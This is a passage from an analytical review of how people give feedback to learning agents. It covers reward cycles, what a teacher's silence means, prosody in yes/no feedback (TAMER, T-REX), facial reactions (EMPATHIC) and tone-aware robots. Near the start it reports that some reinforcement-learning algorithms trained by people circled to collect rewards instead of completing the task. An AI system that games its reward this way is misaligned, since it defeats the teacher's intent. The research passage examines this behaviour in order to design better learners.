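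Relabelling the scale made no detectable difference. With physical labels (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), 36 of 40 people produced a cycle, compared with 35 of 40 when the labels were all scolding or praise. Participants in the original version gave no more reward than punishment overall, unlike the teachers in Sophie's Kitchen. These participants had to respond to every step, and the dogs took every possible step once, including all the bad ones. The positive bias therefore seems to depend on the situation, particularly on whether teachers can choose not to respond to a mistake.

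Next, the researchers showed people a single dog that improved over several days regardless of their feedback. After two perfect days, the six-step loop still earned an average of 0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the average fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People gradually reduced their rewards for the intermediate steps but did not stop giving them.

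In the final three experiments, each with 180 participants, people trained real learning algorithms. Two of the six algorithms treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted, and the other four tried to maximize it. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the first two reliably learned to go home. The others circled to collect rewards. They could have been taught, since simulated teachers who used incentives properly could train all six. People whose dog was exploiting their rewards did not cut back on rewards any more than people whose dog was learning well. In one experiment, people gave more rewards to the algorithms that were best at planning how to collect them. Results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog.

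These teachers may have intended to provide incentives and simply designed them badly. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake, so we can't infer a teacher's intent from a cycle alone. The teachers' failure to change their feedback while they watched a dog circle is better evidence of their intent, but they may not have understood why it was circling. The virtual dogs also had no desires of their own, whereas a real dog might get tired of walking in circles. The researchers accept that people may combine the two uses, and that a treat can mean "correct" partly because it is pleasant. But they do establish that people's feedback is badly suited to a learner that adds it up, which is enough to guide the design of an algorithm whatever the teachers intended.

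The same danger arises with two buttons, since the +1 and −1 in the example above are a "yes" and a "no". TAMER and policy shaping avoid it because they do not add up future verdicts. There is also some evidence that human learners look for the message in feedback. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

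### What a teacher means by saying nothing

A teacher can also communicate by withholding feedback. Allowing silence as well as "yes" and "no" raises the theoretical maximum from 1 bit per action to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A learner can use the silence only if it knows the teacher's habits. Some dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and ignore the rest, so their silence means "wrong", while silence from a teacher who comments only on mistakes means "right".

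Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turned this into a probability model. The teacher judges whether an action is right and makes a mistake with probability ε. They then stay silent with probability μ⁺ if they think the action was right, and μ⁻ if they think it was wrong. The chance of silence is therefore

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right action
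- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong action

The learner compares these two numbers using Bayes' rule. The table assumes a 5% error rate and four possible actions, one of them right, so the learner starts out 25% sure that any given action is right. For each habit, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are either 0.1 or 0.9.

| Teacher's habit | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action | Probability that the action was right, given silence |
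|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on nearly everything | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Mostly praises | 14% | 86% | 5% |
| Mostly criticizes | 86% | 14% | 67% |

An explicit "yes" raises the probability to 86% and an explicit "no" lowers it to 2%, whatever the teacher's habit. Silence from a teacher who mostly praises is therefore nearly as informative as a "no". If the learner mistakes that teacher for one who mostly criticizes, it will interpret the same silence as approval of a wrong action.

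Loftin and colleagues studied people's feedback habits by having them train a virtual dog to chase away rats that appeared at the edges of the screen. Teachers could reward, punish or do nothing, and could not vary the strength of a reward or punishment. The researchers counted a teacher as mostly praising if they responded to more than half of the right actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones, and defined the other habits in the same way. In two studies with volunteers, teachers mostly praised in 125 of 227 training sessions, commented on both right and wrong actions in 93, mostly criticized in 6, and rarely responded in the other 3.

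These volunteers included people from online dog-training groups. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on praise. But among paid online workers, 86% of 519 sessions had feedback on both right and wrong actions, and only 11% had mostly praise. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference. The meaning of silence therefore depends on who is teaching, and an algorithm tuned to dog trainers could do badly with everybody else.

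Some teachers also changed their habits partway through. One participant described ignoring the dog's early mistakes because it was new to the task, then punishing mistakes once it had learned. The same person gave up to five rewards for a single success, which shows that people can convey the size of a reward by pressing a fixed button repeatedly. The researchers' algorithms used only the last press, partly so that teachers could correct a slip. The researchers also doubted that stronger or repeated feedback always reflects a better action, since it may only reflect the teacher's frustration.

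Loftin and colleagues' I-SABL algorithm learns a teacher's feedback habits during training. Once explicit feedback has established the right action in some situations, it can estimate how often the teacher is silent after right and wrong actions there, then use that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. They compared it with SABL, a version that ignored silence because it assumed teachers were equally likely to comment on right and wrong actions. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Only 26 people completed training in this comparison, and most of them had experience with dogs and relied on praise, which gave I-SABL a lot of informative silence.

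In an earlier comparison with other volunteers, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, while two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward did so in 17% and 19%. Since SABL ignored silence, its advantage must have come from treating yes and no as evidence about the right action.

Experiments with simulated teachers showed more clearly how misreading silence harms learning. In a larger grid world with a teacher who mostly praised, I-SABL identified the goal after about 69 steps on average, while SABL needed about 153. A version of SABL that assumed the teacher mostly criticized failed in most runs. When the teacher did mostly criticize, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses, because it correctly treated the many silences as approval. Unlike people, these simulated teachers followed the algorithm's own model exactly.

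### Telling teachers what silence means

Cederborg and colleagues tested the effect of telling teachers how an agent will interpret their silence. In the study, 26 volunteers watched videos of the game Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the feedback could not come from differences in the agent's play. With no instructions about silence, people stayed silent 30% of the time.

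The researchers then told half the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same games again, mirrored so that they would look new. An agent using policy shaping learned from each set of feedback, and the researchers averaged its score over 1,000 games.

| Source of feedback | Score on first board | Score on second board |
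|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Feedback from people without special instructions beat feedback from the simulated teacher, or oracle, which the researchers had expected to do best. The oracle knew one way of winning and marked any departure from it as bad, even if the move was part of another winning strategy. People accepted several good strategies. A simulated teacher that recognized every winning move might well have beaten them. Experiments that use a rigid oracle like this one in place of human teachers can underestimate how useful human feedback is.

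Telling people that silence meant "good" made their feedback less useful, while telling them it meant "bad" made little difference. Everyone received these instructions second, so fatigue or practice might have affected both groups, but neither would explain why only one group did much worse. The wording of the instructions can therefore affect the results even when teachers are allowed the same signals.

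The agent did best when it treated silence as approval, even with feedback from people who had been told the opposite. Dog trainers' silence usually meant "wrong", and the games in the videos may explain the difference. The experimenters had played them, and most of the moves were sensible. Labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad", so treating silence as approval would have helped even if people's silences were meaningless. Loftin and colleagues' dog, by contrast, started with no training and made many mistakes. The best way to interpret silence therefore depends on how often the learner's actions are right as well as on how the teacher behaves.

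### What teachers would do without a fixed channel

All these studies gave people a reward channel and recorded how they used it, sometimes beyond its intended purpose. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) provided no such channel and asked people how they would like to teach. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. The videos showed each robot early, midway and late in its training, and after each video the participants wrote how they would help the robot learn. From the 204 answers, the researchers developed a framework called TOSS, which stands for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies.

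A trigger is whatever in the robot's behaviour prompts the teacher to step in. Some participants judged the robot against what the task required, while others judged it against its own earlier performance. An objective is what the teacher wants to change, such as how smoothly the robot moves, whether it completes a step of the task, or the information it has about the room.

Participants proposed five kinds of signal: evaluative feedback, demonstrations, corrective advice (such as slowing the arm down), information (such as a map of the furniture) and deliberately withholding help, for instance to see whether the robot could manage alone. Only evaluative feedback fits a yes/no channel directly, although teachers can withhold help by staying silent. Corrective advice, demonstrations and information provide what a yes or no leaves out, especially how to correct a mistake.

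Strategies describe the teacher's broader plan, and some involved no feedback. Besides guiding the robot step by step, participants proposed giving it new sensors or a gripper, removing some of the vases it kept hitting, leaving it to explore, or supervising it once it had mastered the task. A person who thinks the robot needs a better gripper cannot express this with a "no", and the robot may respond by abandoning a sensible movement.

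Hilpert and colleagues chose not to let participants interact with the robots because live teachers adapt to a learner's flaws, as they did in Sophie's Kitchen, so participants never had to carry out their own suggestions. Writing "provide a map" takes little effort, and asking people how they would help prompts advice more than a verdict. One researcher did most of the coding, though colleagues reviewed the categories, and Hilpert and colleagues call the results exploratory. The study is good evidence of the range of things people think of doing, but weaker evidence of how often they would do each one.

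It also cannot show whether the suggestions would have worked, since neither robot learned from them. A map would not help a robot that cannot read one, and a demonstration from someone bad at the task may do more harm than a plain "no". The test of guidance in Sophie's Kitchen measured learning, but it added a channel to a graded slider, so it cannot show what teachers lose when they have only two values. To measure that loss, an experimenter would have to give comparable groups of teachers the same task and restrict only some of them to "yes" and "no". The experimenter would also need a learner that can use whatever the other teachers say, and would then compare how well the agents perform.

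## Experiments that allow only the words "yes" and "no"

Teachers who may say only "yes" or "no" can still convey how bad a mistake was by murmuring "no" or shouting it. Knierim and colleagues used this restriction to keep differences in wording out of their results while they studied prosody, which is how somebody says a word: its pitch, loudness, energy, length and repetition. They had no comparison group of teachers who could speak freely, so their experiments address what tone adds to a yes or no, but not how much teachers lose by being limited to those two words.

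Tone could in principle raise the limit on information from one bit per verdict to two, because a learner that reliably told a loud "yes" or "no" from a soft one would receive four possible signals instead of two.

### Study 1: a person behind the robot

Fourteen teachers each guided a robot around a grid, where it had to collect an acorn and take it to a squirrel without hitting any of three bombs. The teacher could see everything on the grid but could say only "yes" or "no". The teacher did not know that another participant was steering the robot with the arrow keys while listening to the teacher's voice over the internet. This operator saw only an empty grid and did not know what the task was. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz design and the hidden operator the wizard. Most of the study's 28 participants were students.

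The researchers needed recordings of people teaching with tone to build an algorithm that responds to it, but people may stop using tone if the learner ignores it. In early pilots, the robot followed a fixed route whatever the teacher said, and the teachers' voices became less expressive. The researchers therefore used a human wizard, who could respond to tone without an algorithm, so the teachers had a reason to keep using it.

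The robot moved every 1.25 seconds and wandered at random if the wizard pressed nothing. Each teacher first read a short paragraph aloud, which gave the researchers a sample of their normal voice. The instructions then told teachers that the computer was sensitive to how they spoke, and to imagine talking to a two-year-old or a pet and be "as expressive as possible". After a practice round, each pair played three rounds on the same map from different starting points.

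One drawback is that every teacher had a different learner. Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) found in *How people talk when teaching a robot* that people change what they say and how they say it depending on how well the learner has done. A teacher paired with a slow wizard may therefore sound more exasperated than one paired with a quick wizard, and some of the apparent differences between teachers may be differences between wizards. Cederborg and colleagues avoided this problem in their Pac-Man study by having everyone judge the same videos, but a video cannot respond to the teacher's voice.

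### "No" was louder than "yes"

Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" significantly more loudly and with more energy than "yes". Seven used a significantly different pitch for the two words, but duration and repetition showed no such pattern. As in Sophie's Kitchen, praise was more common than criticism overall, although only five teachers had a significant imbalance.

The loudness and energy results are hardly separate findings. The researchers calculated loudness as the average size of the sound wave and energy as the average of its square, so a word that scores high on one will nearly always score high on the other.

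The words themselves may also account for part of the difference. Every sound in "no" is voiced, while "yes" ends in a hiss that is usually quieter than a vowel and lowers the word's average loudness. The paragraph that teachers read aloud contained neither word, so it could not show how loudly each teacher says them when calm. Holding the vocabulary constant makes one teacher's "no" comparable with another's, but not with "yes".

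Even if teachers did raise their voices to criticize, a learner would gain little from it, because the word "no" already marks the verdict as negative. Tone adds information only if teachers say "no" more loudly for worse mistakes.

### How much the word alone explains

To test for such a link, Knierim and colleagues compared each verdict's prosody with the advantage of the move it followed. They measured advantage against the best possible policy, so the best move scored 0 and all others scored below 0. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow the same order, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

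Loudness and energy correlated significantly with advantage for three of the 14 teachers. The correlations were small, positive for two teachers (0.15 and 0.25) and negative for the third (−0.25). Pitch correlated with advantage for one teacher (0.25), and length and repetition for none. Across the whole group, neither loudness and energy (p = 0.23) nor pitch (p = 0.51) correlated significantly with advantage.

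Before calculating these correlations, the researchers multiplied each prosodic value by +1 if the word was "yes" and by −1 if it was "no". Every "yes" therefore ranked above every "no", regardless of how the teacher said them. The table shows the effect on six invented verdicts at the junction from the first section, where turning right is the best move.

| Move | Advantage | Word | Loudness | Signed loudness |
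|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | Yes | 4 | +4 |
| Right | 0 | Yes | 6 | +6 |
| Straight on | −2 | No | 5 | −5 |
| Straight on | −2 | No | 9 | −9 |
| Left | −6 | No | 7 | −7 |
| Left | −6 | No | 7 | −7 |

This teacher's loudness does not indicate the size of a mistake, since "no" has an average loudness of 7 after both the small mistake and the large one. Signed loudness still has a rank correlation of 0.73 with advantage, but all of that correlation comes from the word. Replacing every loudness value with 1, which leaves only the word, raises the correlation to 0.87.

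We would therefore expect the study's positive correlations even if teachers said "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones in a voice that never changed. Knierim and colleagues corrected for the number of teachers they tested, so the three significant results are unlikely to be due to chance, but these results don't show that tone carried information.

The weakness of the correlations is more surprising. The word alone should have produced a clear positive correlation for nearly every teacher, but 11 of the 14 showed no significant correlation. The robot moved every 1.25 seconds over a network connection, so many verdicts may have come a step late and been paired with the wrong moves in the analysis. Teachers may also have approved any step towards the acorn, including steps that the best policy would not take, or said "yes" to encourage the wizard. Knierim and colleagues suggest that the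 teacher with the reversed correlation put more emphasis on "yes" after poor moves and on "no" after the best ones, but because the values were signed, mistimed words could produce the same result.

The lack of a link across the group is weak evidence that tone is uninformative, because the same test barely detected a link for the words themselves. A better test would examine each word separately. A teacher who says "yes" only to the best moves always says it when the advantage is 0, so the test for that teacher should be whether a louder "no" follows a worse move.

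The study also found that teachers whose jobs involved more teaching got the robot to the goal in fewer steps, relative to the shortest route (r = −0.68). This is plausible, but the number of steps also depended on the wizard's skill, and there were only 14 pairs.

### Testing tone in TAMER

The researchers then tested whether prosody would help an algorithm learn. They gave TAMER recordings from the four sessions with no gaps in the data. One version received only the words, with "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. The other received the average of loudness, energy and pitch, adjusted for the teacher's normal voice and made positive for "yes" and negative for "no". Both learned from the recorded moves and never controlled the robot. To allow for the teacher's reaction time, the algorithm divided each "yes" or "no" among the last three moves according to how likely the teacher was to have meant each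 one.

The measure of success was the number of positions in which the trained agent would choose a best move. The version with prosody did significantly better for three of the four teachers. Its average across all four was also higher, but not significantly.

Because one version learned from words alone, this test separates the effect of tone from that of words, which the correlations do not. However, four teachers are very few. If prosody made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, at least three of the four would favour prosody 31% of the time. The significant results for individual teachers add only limited evidence, since each comes from a single recorded session and cannot show that the same teacher's voice would help in another.

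A simpler explanation could also account for the improvement. Since nearly all the teachers said "no" more loudly, adding loudness gives criticism more weight than praise. This could help TAMER wherever an action has received both, even if the loudness of a particular "no" means nothing. One could test this by shuffling the prosodic values among each teacher's "no" verdicts and, separately, among their "yes" verdicts. If the agent learned just as well from the shuffled values, the benefit would come from the extra weight on "no", which a programmer could add without recording any speech.

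The adjustment for each teacher's normal voice subtracts the teacher's average, so a "yes" spoken more softly than usual gets a negative value. Unless the program corrects for this, it will treat quiet praise as punishment. Knierim and colleagues do not explain how their program handled such cases.

### Study 2: one player and three games

In the second study, one person played three Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders, for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no" to comment on the play. The player knew that an agent would learn from both the keystrokes and the voice, and that it could detect the pitch and intensity of each word. Because the player was teaching by demonstration, the feedback was about the player's own moves rather than a learner's.

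The player sometimes commented on what had just happened and sometimes on what was about to happen, so the researchers added up the points scored from half a second before each word to half a second after it. "Yes" was much more common than "no", which the player used only for rare events such as losing a life. As in the first study, "no" was louder and had more energy on almost every measure.

This time, the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each word, which removes the problem with signed values. The table shows the correlation between a word's average pitch and the points scored around it, and asterisks mark significant results.

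| Game | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Seaquest | 0.20* | −0.77* |
| Space Invaders | 0.37* | −0.38* |

A higher-pitched "yes" went with more points and a higher-pitched "no" with fewer. This is the study's best evidence that tone can convey size, one of the four things a bare yes or no leaves out. But the score in these games does not fall when the player loses a life, so a low number of points around a "no" shows that little was gained, not how serious the mistake was. The player could also see the score, so the voice may partly have conveyed the numbers on the screen, which a teacher in a kitchen or a warehouse would not have.

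The researchers examined nine measures, including the average and maximum of pitch, loudness and energy, and only pitch showed a consistent pattern. In the first study, loudness and energy had more significant correlations than pitch. The two studies therefore point to different features of the voice, but the flaw in the first study's correlations makes this difference hard to interpret.

### Adding the voice to the training

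Knierim and colleagues next added the voice to T-REX, an algorithm that learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). It trains a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of play, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. An agent then learns by trial and error to maximize the predicted reward, and can outperform the demonstrator as a result.

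Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. If R_i is the total reward the network predicts for snippet i, and snippet j comes from a better demonstration, the loss with the voice included is

Loss = −Σ log [exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))] + α · CAL

The first part belongs to T-REX and shrinks as the network gives the better snippet a higher total. The second part is the contrastive audio loss, or CAL, and α sets its weight. For two snippets m and n in which the player said the same word,

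CAL = −log [exp(sim(m, n) / t(m, n)) / Σ exp(sim(k₀, k₁) / t(k₀, k₁))]

sim(m, n) = 1 / (1 + |R_m − R_n|)

t(m, n) = t₀ + |p_m − p_n|

The sum in the denominator covers pairs in which one snippet has a "yes" and the other a "no". The similarity, sim, is 1 if two snippets have equal predicted rewards and falls towards 0 as the difference between those rewards grows. CAL is therefore low if the network predicts similar rewards for snippets with the same word and different rewards for snippets with different words.

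Pitch affects the pull towards equal rewards through t, which is a small constant t₀ plus the rescaled difference between two snippets' average pitches, p. The program rescales these differences within each batch. A smaller t makes the pull stronger. For example, with t₀ = 0.1, two "yes" snippets with a rescaled pitch difference of 0.1 have t = 0.2. If the difference is 0.3, t rises to 0.4 and the pull is half as strong.

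The CAL term depends only on whether two words match, so swapping every "yes" with every "no" would leave it unchanged. The network has to learn from the ranked demonstrations which word goes with better play. CAL also ignores which of two words has the higher pitch, although the correlations suggested that a higher-pitched "yes" means more points.

### What the Atari scores can and cannot separate

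The agents trained with the voice scored higher in all three games. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Game | T-REX | T-REX with CAL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.0 ± 14.9 | 663.3 ± 121.3 | 60% |
| Seaquest | 679.3 ± 14.3 | 704.0 ± 6.0 | 4% |
| Space Invaders | 1,235.2 ± 102.3 | 1,781.3 ± 127.6 | 44% |

These scores can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of the words, because one agent had both and the other had neither. The yes/no labels alone might account for the whole improvement. The appendix contains no version trained on words alone, though one would be easy to make by giving t the same value for every pair, which would keep the labels and remove the pitch. Knierim and colleagues conclude that both words and prosody are useful in guiding T-REX agents, but the experiment supports only the claim that the two together helped in these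 runs.

They trained each agent three times with different random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices made in training), averaged 30 games for each, and reported the highest of the three averages, which favours methods whose results vary more. Suppose two methods both average 1,000 points in the long run, but the standard deviation between training runs is 50 for one and 250 for the other. The best of three runs will average about 1,042 for the steadier method and 1,212 for the more erratic one, although neither is better. If the standard errors in the table describe only the 30 games of the best run, they exclude the variation between runs and so can't show whether one method is better than another.

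Brown and colleagues also reported the best of three seeds, so Knierim and colleagues followed an existing convention and applied it to both agents. The earlier scores give some idea of how much results for plain T-REX can vary. With different demonstrations, it scored 747.3 in Seaquest and 1,032.5 in Space Invaders. The Seaquest score is higher than the 704.0 that Knierim and colleagues obtained with the voice, and the two plain versions differ by 68 points, while the voice added 25. In Space Invaders, the voice added 546 points and the plain versions differ by 203, so that gain is harder to attribute to this kind of variation.

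The formula for CAL is also in some doubt. The earlier May 2024 version of the paper by Knierim and colleagues defines it with an extra weight and a different set of pairs in the denominator, yet gives identical scores. The August version may only correct the description, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

The researchers used one speaker to remove differences between voices, so the results describe only one person. They chose pitch because this player's pitch was correlated with the true score in these three games, then tested it with the same player and games. A designer would not normally have the true score, because T-REX is meant for tasks where nobody can write down the reward. They would have to guess which feature of a new teacher's voice to use, and the first study suggests that this varies between teachers.

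### What the two-word rule controlled

Allowing only "yes" and "no" removed one important confound. Knierim and colleagues mention an earlier robot that learned from a vocabulary of 250 words, with fixed rewards such as +50 for "excellent" and −50 for "terrible". Someone who shouts "terrible" conveys the size of the mistake through both the word and the volume, so a study that measured only loudness would attribute to the voice information that was also in the word. With two words, this can happen only to the extent that people say "no" more loudly than "yes".

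Allowing only "yes" and "no" also made the voice easier to measure. To find the pitch or loudness of a word, a program has to detect where the word begins and ends. In *Toward Real Time Word Based Prosody Recognition*, Tilson and Förster tested a commercial speech recognizer on a recording of someone talking freely to a robot. It missed about 30% of the total duration that human transcribers had marked as words, and a similar share of the duration it marked fell outside those words. One misplaced boundary often shifted the boundaries of the words that followed. An isolated "yes" or "no" has fewer neighbouring words that could cause such errors. The problem may remain, though, because Knierim and colleagues calculated the length of each word from automatic timestamps, and errors in these could hide a real effect of length.

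A listener can separate tone from wording only if the same word occurs with different meanings. In one test in *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026), a robot that has picked up one of two identical bottles must keep it if it hears "Yes!" and switch to the other if it hears "Yes?". The robot succeeded 89% of the time. Knierim and colleagues coded every "yes" as +1, which would count "Yes?" as approval.

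### Did the rule make teachers exaggerate?

A teacher who cannot say "no, the other way, quickly" may express the urgency by saying "no" more loudly. If so, the word limit partly created the expressive speech being studied, and tone would carry less information once teachers could use other words.

Some evidence from free speech suggests that the yes/no rule is not the only reason people speak expressively to robots. Kim and colleagues let people say whatever they liked to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down, and they spontaneously used intensely emotional tones. In *Robots Learning to Say 'No'* (2018), people taught a child-like humanoid robot with no limits on their speech, and words such as "no" stood out in pitch, energy and length when the speaker was forbidding something. However, one robot resembled an animal and the other a child, which may encourage people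 to speak this way.

Teachers of a less endearing robot sounded calmer. Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, recorded 18 people showing an industrial robot arm how to open a box and cut wooden fruit. Annotators labelled most of the speech as normal in tone. People asked to narrate expressed frustration for about 2% of a demonstration and surprise for about 3%, while those who knew only that the robot could hear them showed almost none of either. The participants were demonstrating a task rather than judging a learner, so they had less reason to show emotion.

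In the first study by Knierim and colleagues, every teacher was limited to "yes" and "no" and strongly encouraged to be expressive, so we can't tell which of the two shaped the teachers' voices. An experimenter could find out by comparing four groups that combine two vocabularies (free speech or only "yes" and "no") with two instructions (be expressive or speak normally). If restricted teachers sounded more expressive than free ones under both instructions, the restriction would be responsible.

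Knierim and colleagues acknowledge that allowing only "yes" and "no" makes the feedback less rich and may not represent real interactions, where people say more. They also leave open whether the results apply to other tasks, physical robots or more complex decisions. They call both studies exploratory, the second a pilot, and the results with TAMER preliminary.

### Recording free speech and reducing it afterwards

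The researchers also mention the alternative of letting teachers give richer feedback and converting it to yes or no later. An experimenter would record and transcribe everything, then have a person or a program label each remark as +1 or −1. The tone would still come from the original recording.

If teachers can say more than "yes" or "no" and their recordings are then reduced to labels, wording is again confounded with tone. "Terrible!" and "not quite" both become −1, but the first is likely to be louder, so an analysis of the labels and the tone would attribute to loudness a difference that the words already expressed. Wording also changes the sound directly. A long sentence has more total energy than a short one, and a question tends to end on a different pitch from a statement, whatever the speaker feels about the robot. To avoid such effects, *Representation of perceived prosodic similarity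 of conversational feedback* (2025) asked listeners to compare prosody only between responses with the same wording.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, free speech would also change the session. A wizard who hears "no, the acorn is on your left" turns left and soon finds it, even if the remark is later converted to −1. Teachers who explained well would have faster learners and fewer mistakes to criticize, so their recordings would differ from other teachers' even after every label had become a yes or no. Filtering the audio before it reached the wizard would prevent this, but the learner would then ignore most of what the teachers said, and the pilots suggest that people adapt to that.

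Many of a teacher's remarks do not judge what the learner has done. Kim and colleagues divide what teachers say into direction before the learner acts, guidance while it shows what it intends to do, and feedback once it has finished. A program that had to label every remark +1 or −1 would treat "go left", which is advice about the next move, as a judgement of the last one, so such advice would need a third label.

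Automatic transcription also introduces errors. When Saran and colleagues ran a standard speech recognizer on their recordings, it made about 37 errors per 100 words when people performed the task by hand, and 59 when they moved the robot's arm. Newer software may make fewer errors, but they could still bias the results if annoyed or very emphatic speech is harder to transcribe. The program would then mislabel the most expressive verdicts most often, making tone look less informative than it is.

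A large advantage of recording teachers who speak freely is that an experimenter can reduce their remarks to yes and no at any time, whereas nobody can recover what a restricted teacher would have said. The same recordings could train one agent on the labels alone, another on the labels and tone, and a third on the full remarks. The experimenter could also hold the words constant without forbidding any others, by selecting the moments when an unrestricted teacher said only "yes" or "no". However, people may save a bare "no" for emergencies, when they have no time to explain and are more likely to shout.

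## Experiments that read the teacher's voice and face

Programs that analyse a teacher's tone of voice or facial expression can recover part of what a bare yes or no leaves out. In experiments so far, they have mostly detected whether the teacher is pleased, displeased or unsure, and hardly ever why the teacher feels that way or what the learner should do instead.

### A robot that learned to wave from tone of voice

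In 2007 Kim and Scassellati, in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, described a humanoid robot, Nico, that learned to wave from the tone of its tutor's voice. Nico tried waves that differed in how far and how fast the elbow swung. After each wave the tutor spoke, and a classifier trained on that tutor's speech labelled the remark as approval or disapproval from its sound alone. Nico then used Q-learning, the algorithm Sophie used in her kitchen, to update its estimate of which wave the tutor wanted. In a test with only one tutor, it learned the right wave out of nine possibilities.

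The classifier reduced every remark to one of two values, so Nico was still learning from yes/no feedback. The experiment showed that tone can replace the words "yes" and "no", leaving the tutor free to say anything. A system can learn more than those two words convey only if it detects more than approval or disapproval in the voice, which Knierim and colleagues later tried to do.

### Learning from people who were not asked to teach

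*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* explores how agents can learn from reactions that people have anyway. The researchers filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around an eight-by-eight grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Viewers started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions, and were paid or fined according to its score, so the researchers knew what each event was worth to the viewer. They told viewers only that they were recording reactions for research, and explained the study afterwards.

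Several design details encouraged visible reactions. Viewers chose their own taxi, though the choice affected only its appearance. The taxi headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random and sometimes changed its plan on the way.

Six of the researchers first tested whether a person could interpret the recordings. They watched each viewer's face alongside the taxi's movements, with the objects disguised, and tried to rank the three types of object by value. Guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order. The six averaged 60%, and only the best individual score, 78%, was significantly above chance.

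In the automatic version, software called OpenFace measures facial muscle movements and head position in each frame of video. A neural network then uses a short stretch of these measurements to estimate the probability that the taxi has just hit a passenger, a roadblock or a parked car. The network receives no information about the taxi or the grid, so the researchers could also try it on another task.

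To learn from a live viewer, the agent driving the taxi keeps a probability for each of the six ways of matching the three types of object to the three values. Suppose the taxi hits a blue object, and the network estimates from the viewer's face a 60% chance that the object is worth +6, a 25% chance that it is worth −1 and a 15% chance that it is worth −5. If all six matchings were equally likely beforehand, at about 17% each, the two in which blue objects are worth +6 rise to 30% each. The two with −1 fall to 12.5% each, and the two with −5 fall to 7.5% each. The agent repeats this calculation after every event and follows a near-optimal policy for the most probable matching.

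| Test | Viewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the objects in a session held back from training | The same 17 people | Better than chance (p = 0.002) |
| Train a taxi live | 10 new people | Nine of the 10 taxis earned more than one driving at random |
| Rank eight movements of a robot arm that sorted cans for recycling | 14 of the 17 | Rank correlation of 0.70 with the true values (p = 0.03) |

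The live test is the closest to real training, but it was informal. Because of the pandemic, the researchers tested friends at home, without payment or a practice drive, which may have weakened the viewers' reactions. In seven sessions, the matching rated most probable at the end led to the best behaviour, but the taxi's confidence in a right or nearly right answer was high in only three. The can-sorting result depends on averaging all the viewers' reactions, so it doesn't show that a robot could learn this task from its owner's face alone.

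Viewers' faces showed whether an event was good or bad more clearly than how bad it was. Their gestures were very similar around the $1 and $5 crashes. When the researchers started the calculation with a strong but mistaken belief, the hardest mistake to correct was a swap of these two penalties.

The researchers also tried to predict the advantage of each action from viewers' faces, but their network did no better than guessing the average every time. They suspect this is because a face looks much the same from one step to the next, while the advantage can change abruptly. A system that can recognize a crash from someone's face would therefore still lack the information that COACH needs.

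Smiles were common but had little connection with good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. Nods, which typically started about a second and a half after a good event, and frowns, which typically started about as long after a bad one, were more useful.

### "Yes!" and "Yes?"

In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm*, a robot system called HEAR had to keep a bottle when it heard "Yes!" and switch to another when it heard "Yes?". It succeeded in 89% of 100 simulated trials. Two other robot models succeeded in 70% and 59% of trials when they received only a transcript of the speech, and in 73% and 60% when they instead received a picture of the sound wave, which shows loudness but hardly any pitch.

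The score of 70% is surprisingly high because both instructions contain the same word. If they were equally common, a robot with only the transcript should have succeeded about half the time. The speech recognizer may have added a question mark to some transcripts, which would have revealed the tone. HEAR also differs from the other models in its underlying language model and its memory for sounds, so tone may not explain all of its 19-point lead. The researchers also tested HEAR on a physical robot, but on other tasks, such as answering a phone and switching off an alarm clock.

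### How much an assistant gains from knowing that the user is unsure

In *Hear2Act*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps an assistant to know that a user has doubts. In each of 480 scenarios, a simulated user asks for something such as a cheap flight, and the assistant has to find the best of 11 options. The user also has three needs they do not mention at first, such as flying nonstop and during the day. In one version, when an option fails to meet one of the two less important needs, the user says so: "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other, the user says only "That could work", in a hesitant voice.

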